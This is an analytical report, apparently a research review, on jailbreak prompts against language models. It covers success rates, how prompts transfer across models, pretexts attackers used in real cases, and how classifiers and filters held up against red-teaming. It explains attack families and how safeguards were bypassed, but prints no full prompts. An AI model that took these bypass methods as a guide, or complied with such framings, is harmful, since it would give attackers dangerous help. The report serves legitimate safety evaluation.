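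Jailbreaks grew longer over the year, and their length peaked in the three months when OpenAI released major updates. People seem to have added techniques when the old prompts stopped working. But longer prompts were not clearly more successful, since the rank correlation between length and success was 0.16, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The trend is therefore better evidence that writers believed the additions helped than that they actually did.

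### How well the shared prompts worked

To find out what the prompts could do, Shen and colleagues ran a benchmark. They took five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters and combined them with 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's policy restricted. They asked every question five times, which made 107,250 queries for each of six models. The table gives the percentage of answers that counted as successes, first for all the questions and then for those about illegal activity:

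| Model | All questions, plain | All questions, average jailbreak | Illegal activity, plain | Illegal activity, average jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 5.3 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44.2 | 68.5 | 1.3 | 54.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8 | 55.5 | 12.7 | 49.3 |
| ChatGLM | 59.7 | 68.1 | 11.3 | 46.8 |
| Vicuna | 47.7 | 65.6 | 6.7 | 52.6 |
| Dolly | 85.7 | 87.0 | 77.3 | 77.2 |

The questions about illegal activity test transfer better than the full set does, because five of the six models usually refused them without a jailbreak. On those five models, the average jailbreak succeeded between 47% and 54% of the time on these questions. Transfer looks less even across all questions, with a gain of 27 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and less than 3 on PaLM 2, but the models answered many of those questions without a jailbreak. For example, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the plain questions on political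 lobbying, and the jailbreaks lowered that to 90%, partly because the model refused to do anything outside its role when playing some of the characters.

That is good evidence of prompt transfer among 2023 models, because most of the prompts had been written for one of them. On FlowGPT, a website that asked uploaders to name the intended model, 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5. The sixth model, Dolly, rarely refused even without a jailbreak.

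The study's best-known finding is that five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its benchmark. The researchers also observed that the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days. Questions that the models would have answered anyway explain only part of the 95%. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered at most 13% of the questions in six of the 13 categories, so even a prompt that succeeded every time in the other seven would have to average 89% in those six to reach 95% overall. However, the researchers picked these five as the best of 55 after seeing the results.

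### Persistence and popularity

A prompt can stay online for 240 days without working for 240 days, since nobody has to take down a post when a developer fixes the weakness. Shen and colleagues could check this by running the same prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version (2023) | Large clusters, average (%) | Large clusters, best prompt (%) | Small clusters, average (%) | Small clusters, best prompt (%) |
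|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 | 100 |
| June | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 100 |
| November | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 | 86.7 |

The prompts worked almost as well after the June update as before it, then lost most of their effect in November. Three of the large clusters were still gaining posts in December. Some of those posts may have been for other models, but a reader could not have told from the dates alone which prompts still worked.

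It is equally hard to tell why a trend ends. The simplest "Do Anything Now" cluster gained its last prompt on 11 October, almost four weeks before the November version came out. Shen and colleagues suggest that continued patching ended the cluster. OpenAI may have changed the ChatGPT product before releasing that version to developers, but users may also have moved on to newer prompts.

Popularity was only a modest guide to effectiveness. In March, 129 randomly chosen prompts from small clusters, which few people had shared, had an average success rate only 4 percentage points below that of prompts from large clusters. Prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time were more common in the large clusters (15 of 55) than in the small ones (16 of 129). By November, the less popular prompts did better. This would make sense if OpenAI had concentrated on the most widely shared prompts, in which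 case popularity shortens the time a prompt keeps working.

The largest bias in shared prompts is that people post what worked for them and seldom what failed. Commenters often argued about whether a prompt worked, so other users evidently could not always repeat the poster's success. The 1,405 prompts show what people thought worth sharing, but not how many attempts they made. WildTeaming's collection of techniques has a similar bias.

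### Attempts by 48 students

Researchers can also record failed attempts by giving people a task and keeping everything they write. *Do Anything Now* has no such record, but two later studies recruited participants. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) examined how 92 people with varied expertise created jailbreaks. Giarrusso and colleagues published counts of success and failure for each kind of technique in October 2025.

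The participants were master's students on a robotics and AI course at Sapienza University of Rome, working in groups. Their target, Minerva-7B, is a small model trained on Italian and English. Some of the nine tasks were ordinary jailbreaking, such as getting instructions that could cause physical harm. In others, the students tried to make the model show bias, invent facts, break arbitrary rules in its system prompt or reveal a hidden word. Not all of these tasks involve safety training, so some successes would not be jailbreaks in the sense used here.

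Of 1,364 conversations, 185 succeeded, or 13.6%. The table shows some of the results by label, and one conversation can have several labels. The last column is a standard 95% interval calculated from the counts, which indicates how far chance alone could have moved each rate:

| Label | Conversations | Successes | Rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1 | 13–18 |
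| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9 | 10–15 |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2 | 13–23 |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4 | 6–15 |
| "Do Anything Now" | 22 | 7 | 31.8 | 16–53 |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4 | 3–13 |

"Goal conflict" covers prompts that give the model competing aims, such as an order to disregard its earlier instructions. "Do Anything Now" prompts combine this with fiction, so conversations that use them also count towards the first two rows. Because a conversation can have several labels, the successes across all labels in the study add up to 330, although only 185 conversations succeeded.

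Judging by the counts, impersonation and fiction probably did better than asking directly. The difference between impersonation and goal conflict is small, and it is hard to interpret because the two groups share many conversations. "Do Anything Now" had the highest success rate in the table, but three fewer successes would have lowered it to 18%, close to several of the others.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if every conversation were an independent trial. The researchers counted branches of a conversation separately, and one student could contribute many similar branches. The students also chose their own techniques, and may have saved elaborate prompts for tasks where simpler ones had failed. The tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Attempts to break the arbitrary rules succeeded 48% of the time, and "Do Anything Now" ranks as the most effective combination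 only when that task is left out. The students tried "Do Anything Now" on four of the nine tasks and succeeded at least once on each.

The counts are more reliable as a record of what novices try. Role play was the most common ingredient of combined attacks. It was used 331 times, and 240 of those uses had the model act as an imaginary AI. Thirty-six of the 48 students presented a request as harmless research, training or a game, and this was the only technique that succeeded at least once on every task. Prompts in the style of "Do Anything Now" still worked in 2025 on a model from a smaller developer, long after OpenAI had dealt with many of the original texts.

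Giarrusso and colleagues also tested how easily a jailbreak can be recognised afterwards. They gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded. GPT-5 identified 60 as jailbreak attempts, or 71 when the prompt included the researchers' list of techniques. Evidence about real misuse comes largely from companies examining their own logs, and a company that searched its logs this way would miss at least a fifth of such successes.

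### False roles in real misuse

When attackers use false roles, they often take the role themselves instead of giving it to the model. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that the attacker had already broken into. Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a "capture-the-flag" contest, a legitimate hacking competition, and Gemini gave useful help. According to Google, the attacker kept using this pretext for several weeks. An Iranian group posed as a student working on a final project or as the writer of a paper on security.

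These cases are benign context framing, not persona prompts, because the model still speaks as itself. The contest case is unusually informative because the model refused before the user gave the pretext and answered afterward. But it is only one sequence, and the rewording may have changed more than the user's claimed role. Google points out that the same questions would be harmless from a real contestant. The model can't check whether a user is one, and training it to refuse everyone who mentions a contest would mostly deny help to honest users.

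Some attackers do assign a role to the model. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a group that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in software flaws while the group looked for weaknesses in routers and other devices. Google calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking". But many people with no bad intentions also ask a model to act as an expert in the hope of a better answer. Without seeing how Gemini responded to the same request with no role, we can't tell whether the persona overcame a refusal. Professional personas had little effect on their own in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment.

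Two pieces of malware contain fixed prompts that give the model a role. PROMPTSPY, which takes control of Android phones, assigns Gemini a benign persona, which Google believes is meant to bypass safety filters. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program, tells Gemini to act as an expert in disguising code and always calls the newest release of a particular Gemini model. Its prompt therefore has to keep working across versions, because nobody is present to reword it if an update makes the model refuse. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX and strengthened the model against such requests.

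Criminals also sell access to jailbroken models. Sellers on underground markets advertised a service called Xanthorox as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Sellers' descriptions are therefore poor evidence of which model a jailbreak works on.

None of this shows how common false roles are or how often they succeed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases are not typical of misuse, because the company selected the most notable and novel ones. A familiar trick that works every day may never appear in such a report. The reports also change focus. The title of Google's September edition was about the move from prompting to autonomy, and that of its November 2026 edition was about AI agents.

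Each company also sees only part of what attackers do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, so one company's records might show a model refusing a request while another's show a model answering it. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. It discusses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity, 67% of which had used AI to write malware. That figure does not show how many of them needed a jailbreak to do so.

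### Claims that a new model is already broken

People have posted jailbreaks for ChatGPT since the day of its release, and similar claims now tend to follow the launch of any major model. A genuine example proves that a model can be jailbroken, but it is weak evidence about how often the model fails.

Even a model that rarely fails is likely to be jailbroken on its first day if enough people try. Franco's fixed disguises succeeded on Claude Fable 5 about 0.036% of the time. If curious users made 10,000 attempts on the first day with the same chance of success, they would produce three or four successes on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 97%. A model that was jailbroken a hundred times as often would lead to the same headline. Nobody posts the number of failed attempts, which would be needed to tell the two models apart.

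A screenshot also leaves out most of what a benchmark has to specify. It may not show whether the model would have answered the plain request or whether the rest of the answer was accurate, and it can't show whether the prompt works for other requests or on other models. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, with 72 requests per domain in their full test. When they labelled answers by hand, they judged the whole text and ignored compliant-sounding openings, which are often the part that fits in a screenshot.

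A jailbreak claim is more useful if it includes the full prompt and the model version, so that others can repeat the test. But publishing the prompt helps attackers, and it also helps the developer block the prompt, after which a true claim can look false to anyone who checks. Researchers who report a jailbreak privately avoid helping attackers but leave the public with little to verify.

### Whether the mechanism survives the patch

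Timm and colleagues rewrote public prompts because they expected companies to have patched the exact texts. They held that what transfers is "the underlying mechanism, adapted to a fresh construction". In this report's terms, they expected method transfer to outlast prompt transfer. They did not test this expectation, because they did not run the original prompts alongside the adapted ones.

The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused even to add one and one when the question was placed inside jailbreaks that had stopped working. The question was harmless, so the model must have been reacting to the text around it. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks, and tested it by altering the prompts slightly. Paraphrasing them with a language model raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 71%, and random typing errors in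 a tenth of the words raised it to 86%.

The average prompt recovered much less. The most effective kind of alteration raised its success rate from 10% to 39%, compared with 69% before the update, so some of the protection survived small changes in wording. These changes kept nearly all of the original prompt. Timm and colleagues instead wrote new text around an old idea, which might better evade a safeguard that recognises wording.

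Companies also differ in how much they patch. Shah and colleagues' persona prompts from 2023, for example, still worked on later open-weight models. Those prompts were less famous than "Do Anything Now", and the developers may never have trained against them. A public prompt is most likely to fail on a model whose developer watches the forums and can update a hosted service quickly.

The mechanism doesn't always keep working either, as the failure of AIM and similar prompts on Claude v1.3 suggests. In 2026, some flagship models resisted every adapted prompt that Timm and colleagues tried. Their judgement is best read as a claim that developers usually start by blocking a specific text, which is easy to get around, and that blocking the mechanism takes more work and may come later or not at all.

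### Few traces of many-shot attacks

Almost all of this evidence concerns personas, pretexts and combinations. The posts Shen and colleagues collected end in December 2023, a few months before Anil and colleagues described many-shot attacks. In the large cluster with the longest prompts, the average prompt was 1,122 tokens, about the length of three exchanges in Anil and colleagues' attacks.

The student experiment adds little evidence about many-shot attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues grouped many-shot prompts with false premises and requests that escalate over several turns, under the category of data poisoning. At least 12 of that category's 34 successes came from escalation alone. Their example of a many-shot prompt has three questions, which was too few to have any effect in the tests on Claude 2.0. The category's 17% success rate is therefore not an estimate for many-shot attacks.

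The closest case to a many-shot attack in the threat reports is an add-on for Anthropic's coding tool that Google saw attackers experiment with, which draws on more than 85,000 real software flaws. The add-on relies on in-context learning, as a many-shot attack does, but its examples are meant to make the model better at finding flaws, whereas a many-shot attack uses invented exchanges to make the model stop refusing.

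Attackers may have little use for many-shot prompts if a sentence about a contest is enough to jailbreak a model. But they could also be using them without leaving much public trace, since a 70,000-token prompt is awkward to post on a forum and a program can send one through an API without anyone posting it. The lack of sightings is weak evidence that nobody uses the attack, and the case for taking it seriously rests almost entirely on laboratory tests.

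## How the three families fare against the safeguards of 2026

Many of the results so far come from open-weight models, which have no external safeguards unless whoever runs them adds some, or from commercial models that companies have since replaced. An attacker faces more safeguards on a leading hosted model in 2026. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists five practices that developers use against the most serious misuse: filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, post-training, monitoring, limits on access, and tests before release. Data filtering can help even when a jailbreak succeeds completely, because the model never learned the dangerous material. A jailbreak has to defeat two of the other layers, post-training and monitoring.

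### What each layer should stop

Trained refusals work best against prompts that resemble the training examples, so they should be most effective against well-known personas. Companies also train models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. Timm and colleagues recommend that a user's message should not be able to switch off safety behaviour, redefine the model's role or authorise restricted content. Persona prompts attempt roughly these things, and many compositional prompts contain similar orders. A many-shot attack need not give any orders, so ranking instructions by source should be less effective against it.

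Some developers also train models to reason about their policies before answering, a method called deliberative alignment. This should make fictional frames and combinations of techniques less effective, because they have to keep disguising the request while the model spells out what the user wants. Reasoning also puts the model's own text between the last invented example and the answer, which may weaken the pattern that a many-shot attack relies on. Longer reasoning did make such attacks less successful in Zaremba and colleagues' arithmetic tests.

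Unlike the model, an external filter that checks only the answer is not exposed to the persona or the hundreds of examples, and it has to recognise harmful content whichever family of prompt produced it. Input filters should work best against many-shot attacks, because these contain so much harmful text. Companies can also monitor the model's hidden reasoning, where a plan to comply may appear in plain language even if the final answer is encoded.

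Monitoring a model's internal signals might be especially useful against persona jailbreaks. Chowdhury and colleagues found that models still represented a request as harmful while processing it inside a role-play prompt, even when they then complied. A probe could in principle detect that signal after it has stopped causing refusals. Many-shot attacks may be harder to detect this way, because in Chen and colleagues' tests the models' activations moved closer to those for harmless requests as the number of examples grew.

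Published tests of these layers usually mix many kinds of attack, so most of these expectations remain untested for each family separately.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters for Anthropic's Claude models. The "constitution" is a written list of what the filters should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

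A model without safety training wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers varied these through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, used alone and in combination. They also had a model invent new attacks, including some with very long prompts. The filters therefore trained on data that resembled compositional prompts and, to some extent, many-shot attacks.

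One filter checks the prompt, and a second checks the answer as the model generates it. After every token, the second filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues write that this filter mitigates many-shot attacks, which makes sense because such attacks normally produce harmful answers in plain language.

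To test an early version, they invited 405 people to a bug bounty that paid up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. By a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unprotected model's, nobody got more than six.

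That version also refused far too many harmless requests. The researchers built another version, which covered only chemical weapons, and ran automated tests on it using attacks they had kept out of its training data. The protected model refused more than 95% of these attacks, compared with 14% without the filters. Refusals on Anthropic's real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. These increases are reasonable, but they were measured on a different version from the one that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

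### A cheaper second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes three changes. The old output filter saw the answer without the question, so the paper replaces the separate input and output filters with an "exchange classifier" that judges the answer in the context of the whole conversation. To reduce computation, a small classifier checks each exchange first and passes on only those that look suspicious. In the final system, a probe on the protected model's own activations does this first check.

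The probe costs very little because the model has already computed the activations. In an illustration with Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not condemn a harmless answer. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines the scores:

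z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

A higher z means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

Human testers attacked each system, this time with eight target questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got more than five of them answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The table compares computation with that of the older design:

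| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Computation (%) | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

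The saving in computation is the clearest result. If the older design added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 study, the new one would add less than 1%. The new design refused about 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design refused 0.073% in their own comparison, so the improvement over that system is much smaller.

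The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests, because it rests on a single vulnerability. At the older design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Still, the testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and no attack got all eight questions answered at half the detail of an unprotected model.

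The bounty results do not cover every attacker. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers, after substantial effort and with automated tools. A successful attack may also make the model less capable, an effect called the jailbreak tax. Two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

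### The same 1,500 prompts on several companies' models

Timm and colleagues' July 2026 study is better suited to questions of transfer because it tested the same prompts on models from four companies. Its 67 techniques consist of 23 core strategies, 21 augmentations (including personas and planted examples), 17 transformations and 6 follow-ups. Each prompt had one core strategy and at most one transformation, since models often can't read a request after several transformations.

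The 1,000 random prompts and the 500 designed by an expert both covered the core strategies about evenly. The researchers sent them all through the companies' APIs, with any external safeguards in place.

The 360 harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 in each of these five domains. Half were technical requests whose content is harmful in itself, and half stated a harmful purpose openly. Running every prompt on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers screened the prompts in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

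| Stage | Requests per domain | Success needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 others | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A prompt that passed the third stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first stage probably screened out few such prompts, because a prompt that succeeds on 75% of requests has less than a 3% chance of succeeding on fewer than four out of eight.

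These are the numbers of prompts that were universal in at least one domain:

| Model | Random prompts (of 1,000) | Expert prompts (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

Nearly all of this difference is due to the jailbreaks, because the models rarely answered the requests without one. In ten attempts at each of the 360 requests without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 requests at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

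An expert prompt was much more likely than a random one to be universal on the two weaker models, Grok 4.5 (77% against 6.3%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.2% against 1.8%). Expert prompts were also more likely to work in three or more domains, while random ones tended to work in only one. This is fairly good evidence that skilled selection matters. It doesn't show that the expert's techniques reinforced each other, because the study did not compare each prompt with its best part alone.

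None of the 1,000 random prompts worked, but even if they were a fair sample, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. There are more than a hundred million combinations, so this would allow for some 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

### How the judge's errors affect the counts

Three automated judges, all using GPT-5.4 mini, scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. An answer had to pass all three to count as a success. Timm and colleagues checked the results against human labels for 600 answers and had people re-examine the disagreements. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks.

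Such a high miss rate matters because a prompt needs a measured success rate of 75% to pass. If the judges missed the same share of successes for every prompt, a prompt would need a true success rate of about 98% to pass. In biology, where they missed 33% of successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would usually fall below the threshold. The miss rate must vary between prompts, since ten expert prompts did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3, but the counts of passing prompts are probably too low.

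Missed successes are unlikely to explain the gap between the companies. The miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were similar, at 24.7% and 23.0%. The researchers also checked 100 answers from each of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a predecessor of the Claude models in the main test, and found no successful jailbreaks after the second review.

### Filters and refusals in the same test

The companies' APIs blocked some plain harmful requests before the model had generated anything. The percentages below average the results for the two kinds of request:

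| Model | Biological | Chemical | Cyber | Explosives | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | 1 | 88 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Biology was the only domain in which all four companies blocked most requests in advance, and the only one in which random prompts produced no universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5. This suggests that external filters provided much of the protection, although the judges' high miss rate in biology may have contributed to this result.

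Blocking requests in advance was neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.5's API blocked 39% of chemical requests, yet random prompts still produced universal jailbreaks there. GPT-5.6 Sol's API blocked almost no chemical requests, and no prompt became a universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have relied on the model's own refusals for these requests, or on filters that act later.

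Timm and colleagues also measured robustness by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Dividing their spending on random prompts by the number of universal jailbreaks gives about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A more careful estimate, which discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, gives $102 to $206 per domain for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they estimate that an attacker using the same method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. These costs depend on the researchers' tools, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

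FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result in describing $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, because the study found no universal jailbreak for that model in biology. The statement is more careful about the strongest models, saying that their results are not a "certificate of safety".

### What this adds about transfer

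Every company's model received the same text, so the study measures prompt transfer. Of the 500 expert prompts, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least 116 prompts (385 + 231 − 500), or half of those universal on Gemini, must therefore also have been universal on Grok, though not necessarily in the same domain. The expert had not tuned the prompts to either model. None of the 500 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

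A compositional prompt can thus transfer very well between two models and fail on others of the same generation. The underlying models may differ less than the counts do. A persona might work as well on Claude as on Grok, but a filter might block the request or the answer. The 75% threshold also obscures partial success, since a prompt that worked on half of a domain's requests would count as a failure.

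Timm and colleagues also measured each technique's effect by comparing the success rates of random prompts with and without it. Some techniques raised success across domains on both Grok and Gemini, while others raised it on one model or domain and had little effect or lowered it elsewhere. The five techniques that the expert favoured most, compared with the random selection, all had positive effects. The published chart labels techniques only by number, so readers can't tell how much the personas or the planted examples contributed.

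Random and expert prompts nevertheless exposed much the same weaknesses. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert prompts had a rank correlation of 0.93. Where safeguards were weak, the expert mainly exploited the weakness more efficiently than random prompts did.

Transfer between successive versions of a model can be just as uneven. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, but in the other domains it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without changes. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

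Anthropic's models show a different trend. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI, counted 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because testing was cut short when access to Fable 5 was suspended in June, and all 11 were already known before the model came out. Timm and colleagues found none on Opus 4.8, but they counted only jailbreaks that succeeded on most requests in a dangerous domain, which is probably a much stricter standard than 0DIN's.

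### What the study left out

The study thoroughly tested only one of the three families, compositional prompts. Its prompts could contain a persona, but the published results don't separate persona prompts from the rest. It used few planted examples, whereas Anil and colleagues needed dozens or hundreds to affect Claude 2.0 much. It is also unclear whether the examples reached the models as separate conversation turns, because the report describes each prompt as a single user message, sometimes with follow-ups. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore almost no evidence of how those models would respond to full-length many-shot attacks.

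Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers, although they expect such attacks to be most useful against the best-defended models. They also tested chat models without tools. Because their standard is a minimum, failing it is more informative than passing it.

### Attackers who can adapt

Other tests suggest that persistent attackers can still break models that passed. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article from the security vendor Penligent, summarises the GPT-5.6 system card, in which OpenAI reports its safety tests. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's release, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked in long tasks with tools and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them before Timm and colleagues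 ran their test.

Claude Fable 5 had a similar history. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic restored access on 1 July after addressing the cyber jailbreak that had led the US government to restrict the model. FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, so both zeros come from systems that their developers had recently repaired. Such repairs are normal practice. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes finding attacks on OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, then working with the companies to fix them.

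Longer conversations may also succeed where fixed prompts fail. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted every attempt. Biology was the best-protected domain in Timm and colleagues' study, but the two results are hard to compare directly because the tests used different attacks and may have had different standards for a harmful answer.

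The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the testers obtained a workable attack plan from each in under 12 hours. The tests predate the release of Fable 5, and the GAO's summary doesn't identify which service produced which plan. The tests are evidence that a determined person could get past all four companies' safeguards, but not that one prompt worked on all of them.

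### Results from late 2026

Later rankings also show large differences between models. The security company F5 (2026) placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of its August security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, in agreement with FAR.AI. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for several models released since then. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures the chance that a single attempt will get help with chemical or biological weapons, using attacks of one or more turns:

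| Model | Chemical (%) | Biological (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

These rates are low for a single attempt, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts on chemical weapons would give about a 51% chance of at least one success with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 95% with Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chances are probably lower. A single success would also fall far short of a universal jailbreak.

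In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts. About 2.8% of these succeeded, and nearly three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants could adapt their attacks to each model, so this range is better evidence of how hard the models were to break than of whether the same prompts transferred between them.

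Such comparisons can penalise models that refuse too little while rewarding those that refuse everything. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) therefore scores models both on refusing harmful requests, some disguised with common jailbreak techniques, and on answering harmless requests on similar subjects. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without external filters, as a motivated attacker might. A gap between a closed and an open model on this index may therefore come from the closed model's external filters, even if both models respond to a persona or a planted example in the same way.
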